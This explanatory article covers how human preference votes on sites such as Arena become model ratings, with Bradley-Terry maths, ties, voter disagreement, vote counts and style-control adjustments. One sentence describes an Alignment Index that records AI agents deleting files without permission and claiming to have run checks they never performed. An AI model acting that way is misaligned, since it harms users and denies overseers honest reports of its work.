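# Human preference votes as a way to evaluate language model outputs

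## How a preference vote becomes a score

Preference voting is a way to evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person sends one request to two models, reads both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the one they prefer. A website collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to compute a score for each model. The largest such site is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. The method is meant for requests with no single correct answer.

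Suppose a tenant's heating has been out for nine days. The landlord writes that a plumber can come next month and that the rent is due as usual, and the tenant asks a language model to draft a reply. One good draft is firm, listing the dates, mentioning the duty to repair and setting a deadline. Another is short and friendly and offers to find a plumber who can come sooner. Which is better depends on facts the request leaves out. The tenant may know the lease comes up for renewal in six weeks, or that the landlord has already ignored three polite messages.

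Many tests of language models have a program or a person mark each output right or wrong against a gold answer, which is a reference answer fixed in advance. This works for a question such as the boiling point of water. For the letter, a test writer would have to choose one version as the reference, and a program looking for an exact match would fail every other version, including the good ones. Looser matching would only measure how closely an output resembles the chosen letter. A longer list of acceptable letters would not help much, because the test writer would still know nothing about the lease.

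The letter is a context-sensitive output, meaning its quality depends on who asked for it, why, and what they will do with it. Much of what people type into Chatbot Arena calls for this kind of output. LMSYS, the research collective that first ran the site, sorted 50,000 requests by topic for a December project update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The topics ranged from role-play and story writing to programming advice. One user wanted a scene from a novel about a wicked lamia and a quippy adventurer, and another asked how to balance freedom of speech against misinformation.

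### One vote, step by step

An arena, in lowercase, is any platform that collects users' preference votes on answers to their own requests and publishes a ranking of models. On Arena, the tenant types the request into a text box and two unnamed models answer, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. The tenant then votes for answer A or answer B. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the site's methods, describes two more buttons for people who cannot choose, "tie" and "both are bad". An undecided tenant can also keep chatting with both models before voting. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next comparison.

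A preference vote is one person's choice between two outputs for the same request. Usually, the person can declare a tie and doesn't see the models' names. A vote is decisive if the person picks a winner.

Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, and votes from the separate mode where users pick two named models are excluded. Models sometimes reveal their identity, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations that mentioned a name such as Claude or OpenAI. Some models also have codenames because developers submit them before release.

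The site deliberately asks voters to compare two responses instead of marking each out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that a large and varied crowd would not apply one grading scale consistently. Two tenants might give the same letter a seven and a nine, but both can say which of two letters they would rather send.

### The case for votes, and the alternatives

In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wrote that it is very difficult to write a program that grades answers to open-ended questions, so evaluators usually have to ask people. Chiang and colleagues added that a fixed set of questions becomes a less reliable test over time. The questions can end up in the text on which developers train new models, and a high score may then reflect memory. They also noted that for many complex tasks, nobody can establish a definitive right answer.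 In an arena, users bring new requests every day and judge the answers themselves.

That last feature is the best part of the case. The tenant knows about the lease and the ignored messages, and a hired grader would not. But the advantage reaches only as far as the voter's own knowledge. A tenant can quickly tell whether a letter strikes the right tone. Whether it states housing law correctly is much harder to see, and the tenant votes before the landlord has replied. (Chiang and colleagues did find good agreement between the crowd and expert raters.)

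The requests are real, but visitors to a free site for comparing chatbots are not a random sample of chatbot users. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns and answers averaged 269 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, so most of the votes were judgements on a single short reply.

The main alternatives are automated tests, which score outputs without a person judging each one. An answer-key benchmark, such as the large multiple-choice exam MMLU, is a fixed set of questions scored automatically against reference answers. A code test runs generated code and checks whether it behaves as specified. An automated judge is a language model that scores outputs, or chooses between them, in place of a person. A reward model is a model trained on past preference votes to predict which output people would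 prefer.

### From votes to rating points

Each vote compares only two models. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and some of those pairs will have met rarely or never. Arena therefore needs a way to combine votes from different pairs, and it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The model gives each language model one strength score and predicts the winner of a vote from the difference between two scores:

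P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here P is the probability that a voter prefers A's answer to B's, a and b are the strength scores of the two models, and e is the constant 2.718... If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. As a rises above b, the term with e shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every model's score changes no prediction, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

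Published arena scores use larger units, which come from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the published ratings. This formula describes the same curve as the first on a different scale, and one unit of strength in the first equals about 174 rating points here. Solving for the rating difference shows that when two models have been compared only with each other, the winner leads by 400 × log10(wins / losses) points.

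If model A wins 64 of 100 decisive votes against model B, its ratio of wins to losses is 64/36, or about 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives A a lead of 100 rating points. A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51% of votes, one with a 50-point lead 57%, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. On the leaderboard that LMSYS published in December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo ranked first with 1217 points and Llama-2-70B-chat had 1069. That 148-point gap implies that voters would prefer Llama-2-70B-chat's answer about three times in ten.

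The formula also predicts votes between models that have never been compared. If B wins 64 of 100 votes against a third model, C, then B leads C by 100 points and A leads C by 200, so the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. This is how a site can rank hundreds of models without collecting votes on every pair. The method assumes that one number per model is enough, which fails if, for example, C is unusually good at the things A does badly.

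With many models, no set of ratings reproduces every pair's record exactly, so the computer uses a method called maximum likelihood to find the best compromise. It starts with trial ratings, calculates the probability of each vote's actual result under those ratings, and multiplies the probabilities. Then it adjusts the ratings until the product is as large as possible.

The site more often showed pairs where one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. To keep this from distorting the scores, Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, so a vote on a pair with half the chance of appearing counts double. Arena can also add other quantities to the formula, as it does in style control, which estimates ratings as if the two answers had the same form.

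### Ties and uncertainty

The basic formula uses only wins and losses, so LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose A wins 54 of 100 votes, B wins 26, and 20 are ties. A then has 64 wins and B has 36, and A's lead is again 100 points. If the site dropped the ties and used only the other 80 votes, the lead would be 127 points. Counting ties thus brings the two models' scores closer together, which seems reasonable when voters often cannot tell the models apart.

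A vote of "both are bad" is harder to represent because ratings are relative, and a single vote cannot lower both models' ratings. An arena score therefore does not measure whether an answer was good enough to use. If every voter found two models' answers useless, those models could still rank first and second, provided the rest did worse.

Every rating also depends partly on luck, and a standard way to measure how much is a form of resampling called the bootstrap. If A won 64 of 100 votes, an analyst draws one of those votes at random, notes it, puts it back, and repeats until the new record also has 100 votes. Some of the original votes will appear more than once and others will be missing. The analyst computes A's lead from the new record, then repeats the whole process many times. The middle 95% of the results give the 95% confidence interval. In this example, the new records would mostly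 give A between 55 and 73 wins, which means a lead of 35 to 173 points. With 10,000 votes and the same share of wins, the interval shrinks to about 93 to 107 points.

LMSYS adopted this method for its Bradley-Terry ratings in 2023. Chiang and colleagues later compared it with a direct formula for the error and chose the formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. LMArena, as the company was then called, released ranking code in December 2025 that also uses a formula, partly for speed. Both approaches estimate only how far a rating might move by chance with new votes from similar people on similar requests. Votes from a different group of people could move it further.

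Confidence intervals matter most near the top of a ranking, where models' scores are often close. Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" next to each model's position, giving the best and worst ranks the model could hold. The best rank is one plus the number of rivals whose lower bound is above the model's upper bound. The worst is one plus the number of rivals whose upper bound is above the model's lower bound. For example, a model might have an interval of 1480 to 1500 and three rivals at 1505 to 1520, 1490 to 1510 and 1460 to 1475. Only the first rival is clearly ahead, but the second may be too, so the model's rank spread is 2 to 3. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

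### Why "Elo score" is a loose name

People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the system that chess federations use. The name was accurate at the launch, when Zheng and colleagues did use Elo. In that system a rating changes after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − predicted result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. If K is 20 and two equal players meet, the predicted result for each is 0.5, so the winner gains 10 points. Recent games affect a rating more than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline.

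A fixed version of a language model does not change, but LMSYS found that the Elo ratings it calculated varied considerably. For a while it steadied them by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. The curve that turns a rating difference into a probability stayed the same, which is probably why people still call the ratings Elo.

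Because the new method assumes that a model does not change over time, LMSYS began to rate different versions of a model separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 points, and the June version scored 1152. Voters may have liked the older version better, but even a precise rating also depends on who votes and which opponents are available. LMSYS suggested that the site's users might have changed between the two periods, and that the older version had never faced the newer competitors.

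### Arena from 2023 to 2026

The first leaderboard covered nine openly available models and 4,700 votes, which Zheng and colleagues had collected in about a week. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had around 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That September, the project moved to its own website (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and took the name LMArena. In April 2025, after it had collected more than 3 million votes, the founders announced that they were turning it into a company, though LMArena admitted that it had not fully worked out a business model. It changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

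LMArena has grown quickly since then. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations, over 10 million visitors a month and annualized revenue of $100 million. Many of the votes are not on text. The 50 million LMArena counted between May 2025 and January 2026 included votes on images, video, web design and search. Investors put in another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

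Voters pay nothing. The revenue comes from a service, launched by LMArena in September 2025, that sells detailed evaluations based on users' feedback, and samples of that feedback, to AI developers and businesses that use their models. Some of the companies that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the $100 million is not subscription income, because customers pay according to how much they use. When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest and to keep the public leaderboard free.

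Arena has also begun to measure things other than preference. In July 2026 it introduced a leaderboard based on both votes and factual accuracy. In October it added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they carried out tasks for users. The index records failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have done checks that the model never performed.

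## What theory says about rankings built from votes

A single score per model summarises votes well only if the odds multiply across comparisons. For example, if voters prefer model A to model B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by four to one. This would hold if all the votes came from one typical person whose judgement varied slightly at random. Real voters want different things, so the rule can fail, and the software will still produce a rating for every model even when it fails.

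### Voters who disagree

Suppose three equally large groups of users compare three models. One group ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A and the last C-A-B. A beats B by two to one, because only the B-C-A group puts B ahead of A. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever model a site ranks first, two thirds of users prefer the same rival to it.

Suppose voters prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two-thirds of votes. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating, because maximum likelihood chooses ratings at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With 300 votes on each pair, A wins 200 against B and 100 against C, for a total of 300, and B and C also win 300 each. Equal ratings predict 150 wins in each pairing, which also adds up to 300. The totals match, but the preferred model in each pair has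 a predicted win rate of 50% instead of 67%. The leaderboard would show a three-way tie, as it would if users voted at random, and more votes would only narrow the confidence intervals around that tie.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a more general result. When voters differ in ways the data do not record, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by Borda count, the average probability that a voter prefers an option to each of the others. This is because a model with a higher rating has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted total number of wins is higher, and the predicted totals equal the actual ones. The proof assumes unlimited data and equal numbers of votes on every pair. Chiang and colleagues gave extra weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, which brings Arena's calculation close to meeting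 the second assumption.

Because the Borda count averages a model's win rate over all its opponents, adding a third model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer A to B, so A ranks first. A developer then releases C. The 60 users who prefer A rank the models A-B-C, and the other 40 rank them B-C-A. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but B now ranks first because its average win rate is 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), while A's is 60% (60% against each). The fitted ratings put B 53 points ahead and predict that B would win 58% of its votes against A, when it wins 40%.

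Someone choosing one model for the whole group might reasonably pick B, because it is nobody's last choice, whereas 40 users like A least. Still, most people who see a model ranked first would assume that voters prefer it to the model ranked second.

Votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers without it. A few need the information badly, but their votes count no more than anyone else's, so the developer concludes that the chatbot should leave it out. The paper proves that no method based only on comparisons can always rank options correctly by their average benefit. Bradley-Terry does so in the special case where individual tastes vary around each option's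 average independently and in the same way for every option.

Even complete win and loss totals for every pair of models may not show which voters disagree with each other. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, constructed two populations that rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second consists of ten small groups with mixed tastes, all of which rank f fourth. In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins every pairing with 60% of the vote, so any method that uses only these totals must produce the same ranking for both. The top three models, a, b and c, include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of users like least.

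Haghtalab and colleagues call a top three stable if no more than a third of users prefer the same outside model to all three. The top three for the divided population fails this test because 40% of users prefer f to all three. The researchers also simulated users whose tastes clustered around the 20 largest categories of Arena requests, at three levels of diversity. The Bradley-Terry top five failed the corresponding test at two of the three levels. Their alternative ranking passed at all three, but it needs several votes from the same person, and more of them as the top list gets longer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result that researchers cannot identify the types of voter from pairwise choices and would need people to rank three or more answers at a time.

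### Choosing a mix of models

One proposed alternative to ranking is a maximal lottery, a voting theory idea from the 1960s that assigns each model a probability. A model drawn at random with those probabilities will, on average, win at least half the votes against any fixed rival. In the three-group cycle, each model gets a probability of one third. Against A, the draw is A a third of the time (which counts as half a win), B a third of the time (winning 33%) and C a third of the time (winning 67%), so the average is 50%. In the example with 60 and 40 users, A gets all the probability both before and after C is added, because A beats both rivals.

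In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Arena votes grouped by the language of the prompt. On the pooled votes, the lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, although that model did noticeably worse in some languages. They therefore developed a "robust lottery", which maximises the win rate under the least favourable mix of groups. It divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones.

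For the five pairs of models that language groups disagreed about most, two groups drawn at random favoured different winners 42% to 47% of the time. For example, users writing in other languages liked Gemini 2.0 Flash much better than Opus 4 Thinking, though Opus was the stronger model overall. The typical pair would show less disagreement.

A robust lottery protects only the groups that someone has labeled. Language was the only label in the Arena data, so two English-speaking tenants who want opposite kinds of letter would still be in the same group. The lottery is also more useful to a service that can send requests to several models than to a person who has to choose one.

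### How far real votes depart from the rule

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked the multiplication rule on 1.8 million Arena votes. It held well for unrelated models but not for relatives. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times as large as the ratings predicted, which would turn a predicted 70% into 76%. (The analysis dropped ties. With each tie counted as half a win, the multiplier was 1.19.)

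One explanation is that closely related models respond in mostly similar ways, so voters compare them on the few details that differ and the better one wins more consistently. The effect is awkward for developers, who often want to know whether a new version beats the old one. It hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for which models are related changed ratings by 2.2 points on average, and by no more than 8 points for any model.

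In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) found cycles in Arena data, but the cycles seem to do little damage to the ranking. Averaged over pairs of models, the Bradley-Terry order agreed with 62.6% of votes. Picking the majority winner separately for each pair would have agreed with 63.7%, which may be more than any single ranking can achieve. Bakshi and colleagues likewise found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than models that don't. These results are reassuring about cycles but not about disagreement in general, since the divided population in Haghtalab's example contains no cycle.

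*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) is much more critical. It reports that in about 89,000 Arena comparisons, 72% of decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair of models offset each one. However, one model can still have a clear lead when this many votes cancel. If a model wins 64 of 100 votes, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72% of the votes cancel even though the model leads by 100 rating points.

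Their stronger finding is that separate rankings for each language fitted the votes much better than one global ranking. Grok-4, in the global top five, came last of 52 models among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. But some of the groups had as few as 50 votes, and the researchers measured the fit on the same votes they used to calculate the ratings. With so little data, a ranking can fit chance patterns in the votes and look precise. The held-out tests by Khalaf and colleagues are better evidence that tastes differ by language.

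### How many votes separate two models

Even if one score per model were exactly right, estimating it could take a lot of votes. Suppose A's true share of decisive votes against B is p, and an analyst collects n of them. When p is near one half, the observed share varies around p with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Under the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the analyst declares a winner if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. For a 90% chance of passing that threshold, the true share has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it:

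p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 2.63 / (p − 0.5)²

The number of votes therefore grows with the square of precision, and halving the gap quadruples it.

| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Decisive votes needed | All votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 | 130 | 210 |
| 60% | 70 | 260 | 410 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,050 | 1,630 |
| 52.9% | 20 | 3,200 | 4,900 |
| 51.4% | 10 | 12,700 | 19,700 |

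The last column accounts for votes with no winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of votes in its data were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", which leaves about 64% decisive. The totals for small gaps are probably too low, because people vote for a tie more often when two models are closely matched.

These figures are for direct votes between two models. A ranking also uses each model's results against shared opponents, so it can require fewer direct votes if the odds multiply as they should, but they do not for related models. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes measured the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many the researchers added.

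Lee (2026) uses the same formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* and defines effect size as the win rate minus one half, excluding ties. An effect of 0.10 therefore means a 60–40 split. A reader who misread it as a ten-point gap between the two models' shares (55–45) would plan for 260 votes, when that split requires 1,050.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. Six pairs had an effect of 0.10 or less, and the paper's headline figure of 500 votes applies to the median of those six, a win rate of about 57%. The median win rate across all 34 pairs was 82%, which needs only 26 votes. Most comparisons are therefore easy, but the difficult ones are between models of similar strength, which are the ones people at the top of a leaderboard care about. Lee points out that when a test between similar models finds no difference, the likely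 reason is too few votes, and the models may well differ.

Lee also argues that a fixed set of well-chosen questions makes differences easier to detect. The evidence for this is mixed. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions. But the typical effect was slightly smaller on MT-bench (a median of 0.285, compared with 0.321 on Chatbot Arena), although the two samples contained different pairs of models.

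A site may need fewer votes if it chooses its comparisons carefully. Lee proved that when all kinds of prompt are about equally informative, changing how votes are divided among them doesn't help much. However, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues produced rankings with about 7% to 22% of the votes in three existing data sets. Their program sorts models much as a computer sorts a list of numbers, so it skips many of the possible pairs. Within each pair, it keeps a measure of evidence for each model, which starts at 1 and is updated after every vote. It stops when either measure reaches a preset threshold, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%. Unlike the calculation above, this method lets the analyst check after every vote without raising the error rate.

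The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Choosing informative prompts helped Basu Roy Chowdhury's team only a little, beating random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials, and most of the reduction in votes probably came from skipping pairs and stopping early. The method also lost some accuracy. On the Arena data, the version that used 9.7% of the votes produced a ranking that agreed with 61.0% of all votes, compared with 62.6% for Bradley-Terry on the full set and 50% for a random order. A public arena would struggle to copy the whole method because its users write their own prompts.

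### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings in full. The recalculation confirms every change they report, though a smaller set might have the same effect.

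| Data set | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved the runner-up into first place. The leader and the runner-up were different preview versions of GPT-4, and in the two votes the runner-up had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A surprising defeat has an unusually large effect on a rating in the Bradley-Terry model, because a vote's effect is roughly proportional to the difference between the actual and predicted results. A loss to an equally rated model is 0.5 below expectation, while a loss to a model rated 400 points lower is 0.91 below.

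The researchers deliberately picked the most damaging votes, and losing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. A ranking of NBA teams is just as sensitive by this measure, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Confidence intervals should alert readers to such near-ties, but they are not a complete safeguard. In some arenas, a model that was alone in first place even after allowing for uncertainty lost that position when the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

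MT-bench needed far more removals, which Huang and colleagues suggest is due to its expert voters and carefully written questions. Experts may make fewer careless choices, and questions designed to separate models should produce more consistent winners. However, MT-bench compared only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the scores are further apart. An automated judge's choices on MT-bench were also fairly robust, needing 40 removals out of 2,400 (1.67%), which suggests that the questions or the models explain at least part of the result. The study does not isolate how much the experts contributed.

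It is also unclear what, if anything, was wrong with the influential votes. In the MIT News article *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, said that many looked like mistakes, but that "we can never know what was in the user's mind". The voter may have clicked the wrong button, or may have had a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer. The same uncertainty applies to the other 57,000 votes. A model that wins 64% of the time leads by 100 points whether voters chose it for its accuracy, its friendly tone or its neat headings. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons from wins and losses alone, so they have to look at the answers themselves.

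## Vote records: length, formatting and vocabulary

Arenas keep the text of both answers with each vote, so researchers can count features of the winning and losing answers. Longer answers tend to win. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes an arena inside the company's own chat application, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of votes and lost 20%. The rest were ties, so the longer answer won about 77% of decisive votes.

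These figures don't show that voters like length, because the models that write the most may also be the most accurate. Style control is meant to address this problem by adding presentation features, which are measurable properties of an answer's form, to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Style control step by step

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from August 2024, set out the method. For each answer, a program counts the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. (Models write these in Markdown, a set of plain-text symbols that the website turns into formatting.) The program then converts each pair of counts into a relative difference:

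(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but a reader would notice only the second.

Next, the program divides the relative differences by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary across all the votes. This puts length, headers, bold text and lists on a common scale. For example, if the standard deviation for length were 0.25, a 500-token answer would be one standard deviation longer than a 300-token answer.

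The last step is to add these numbers to the formula that predicts the winner:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

s = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. The new term, s, is the advantage A's answer gets from its form. If both answers have the same form, s is zero and the formula is the ordinary one. LMSYS estimated the four multipliers in 2024. Each is the change in the logarithm of A's odds of winning when A's answer exceeds B's by one standard deviation on the corresponding feature and nothing else in the formula changes.

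Suppose two equally strong models, A and B, answer a request, and A's answer is one standard deviation longer but has the same formatting. Then s is 0.249, and A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. The extra length is equivalent to 43 rating points. One standard deviation more bold text would be equivalent to only 3 points.

A maximum-likelihood fit estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together. It can separate the two because the same model writes longer answers to some requests than to others. If models win more often when their answers are longer than their opponents', length gets a positive coefficient. A model that always writes long answers then loses the part of its rating that length can account for. For example, if A leads B by 60 points on the raw votes and its answers are usually one standard deviation longer, its adjusted lead is about 17 points.

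### What the adjustment changed on Arena

LMSYS also ran the calculation with length alone and with formatting alone. The list coefficient was 0.111 without length and 0.031 with it, so most of the apparent advantage of lists was due to length, since longer answers contain more lists. Adding formatting hardly changed the length coefficient (0.267 without formatting, 0.249 with it).

These are some of the models that moved in the overall ranking at the time:

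| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. Many users had wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the adjusted ranking was closer to what they expected.

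Arena made the adjusted ranking its default view in May 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes the coefficients as fairly stable over time.

LMArena had also tried adding tone to the formula in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025. A language model classified answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the formula included the models' identities and the other features, the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive answers and −0.026 for neutral ones, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no effect. Much of the 64% win rate is therefore probably due to which models write cheerfully, rather than to the tone itself. The adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick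 and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

The same technique can remove influences unrelated to style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026 and found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left. It added a term for position in May. Few people would object to this correction, because an answer's position does not affect its quality. Correcting for length is more controversial, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs.

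### French votes on 116 models

The French government runs an arena, Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA's French conversations, covering 116 models with at least 100 votes each. Some users keep chatting after they vote, so the researchers measured only the text on screen when the user voted.

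They counted the features in Arena's formula, plus code blocks and emoji, and also measured readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. Their main method for measuring variety was to slide a 50-word window along the answer, calculate the share of distinct words in each window, and average the results. A window with 40 distinct words scores 0.8. The simpler method, which divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words, gives lower scores to longer texts because common words keep recurring.

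The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on each feature. All estimates control for which models wrote the answers. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
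| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

In an even match, a 19.0% rise in the odds moves the chance of winning from 50% to 54.3%, equivalent to about 30 rating points. The 11.0% rise for bold text in the joint model is equivalent to 18 points, and the 16.8% rise for vocabulary variety to 27. These numbers are not comparable with Arena's coefficients because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between two counts, whereas LMSYS used the relative difference.

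Every formatting estimate shrinks when the other formatting features are added to the model. Answers with headers usually also have lists and bold text, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. The joint model uses slightly fewer votes (127,092) because some answers were too short for all the language measures. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop in the bold estimate, which was 20.4% on those same votes before the researchers added length and language.

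Of three readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences, two had no detectable effect and the third had a small positive effect (+3.4%). Answers with a larger share of long sentences did slightly worse (−3.6%).

The 8.3% for length probably understates how strongly longer answers tend to win. The joint model also includes the simple vocabulary ratio, which falls as an answer gets longer, so that ratio's coefficient of −26.3% captures part of the advantage of longer answers. Length also matters more when answers are short. One standard deviation more length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% in the half of the data with shorter answers, compared with 6.3% in the half with longer answers. Voters may want a minimum amount of detail and care much less about any detail beyond that.

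Length is less likely to explain the result for vocabulary variety, because length and variety are almost unrelated in these data. The result also held with a different measure of variety (12.7%), and after removing common function words (11.7%) or capitalised words, which are often names (13.3%). But it may reflect content rather than form. A letter to a landlord that mentions the boiler, the lease and the plumber's date uses more different words than one that repeats a general complaint, and is also more useful. The researchers accept that their measure could reflect this kind of specific content.

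Much of the raw pattern came from differences between models, because models that win often also use more bold text and more varied words. Without terms for the models' identities, the estimates were 29.1% for bold text and 32.3% for vocabulary variety, two or three times as large as with those terms.

### Longer conversations and different tasks

About 89% of the votes came after a single request and answer. In those conversations, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1%, compared with 7.4% in conversations with several turns. These estimates come from a version of the model that includes only formatting and limits the influence of extreme cases. With length and language also included, the estimates were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety was only slightly lower in conversations with several turns, at 13.7% compared with 16.2%, and the effect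 of length was 7.7% compared with 10.9%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that bold text helps voters find the main points when they know little else about a model. After several turns they have seen whether it follows instructions and accepts corrections, so they rely less on formatting. However, users choose whether to continue. Those with harder problems may be more likely to keep going, and they might have paid less attention to bold text from the start. The contrast remained when the researchers allowed the effects of formatting to vary by subject, but this does not rule out other differences between the two groups.

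Zilinskas and colleagues also sorted the requests into tasks:

| Task | Bold text | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | +38.9% | −1.5%* |
| Summarising | +34.7% | −4.5%* |
| Code | +28.1% | +13.1% |
| Explanation | +26.7% | −1.0%* |
| Writing | +15.1% | −6.1% |
| Translation | −11.8%* | +23.2% |

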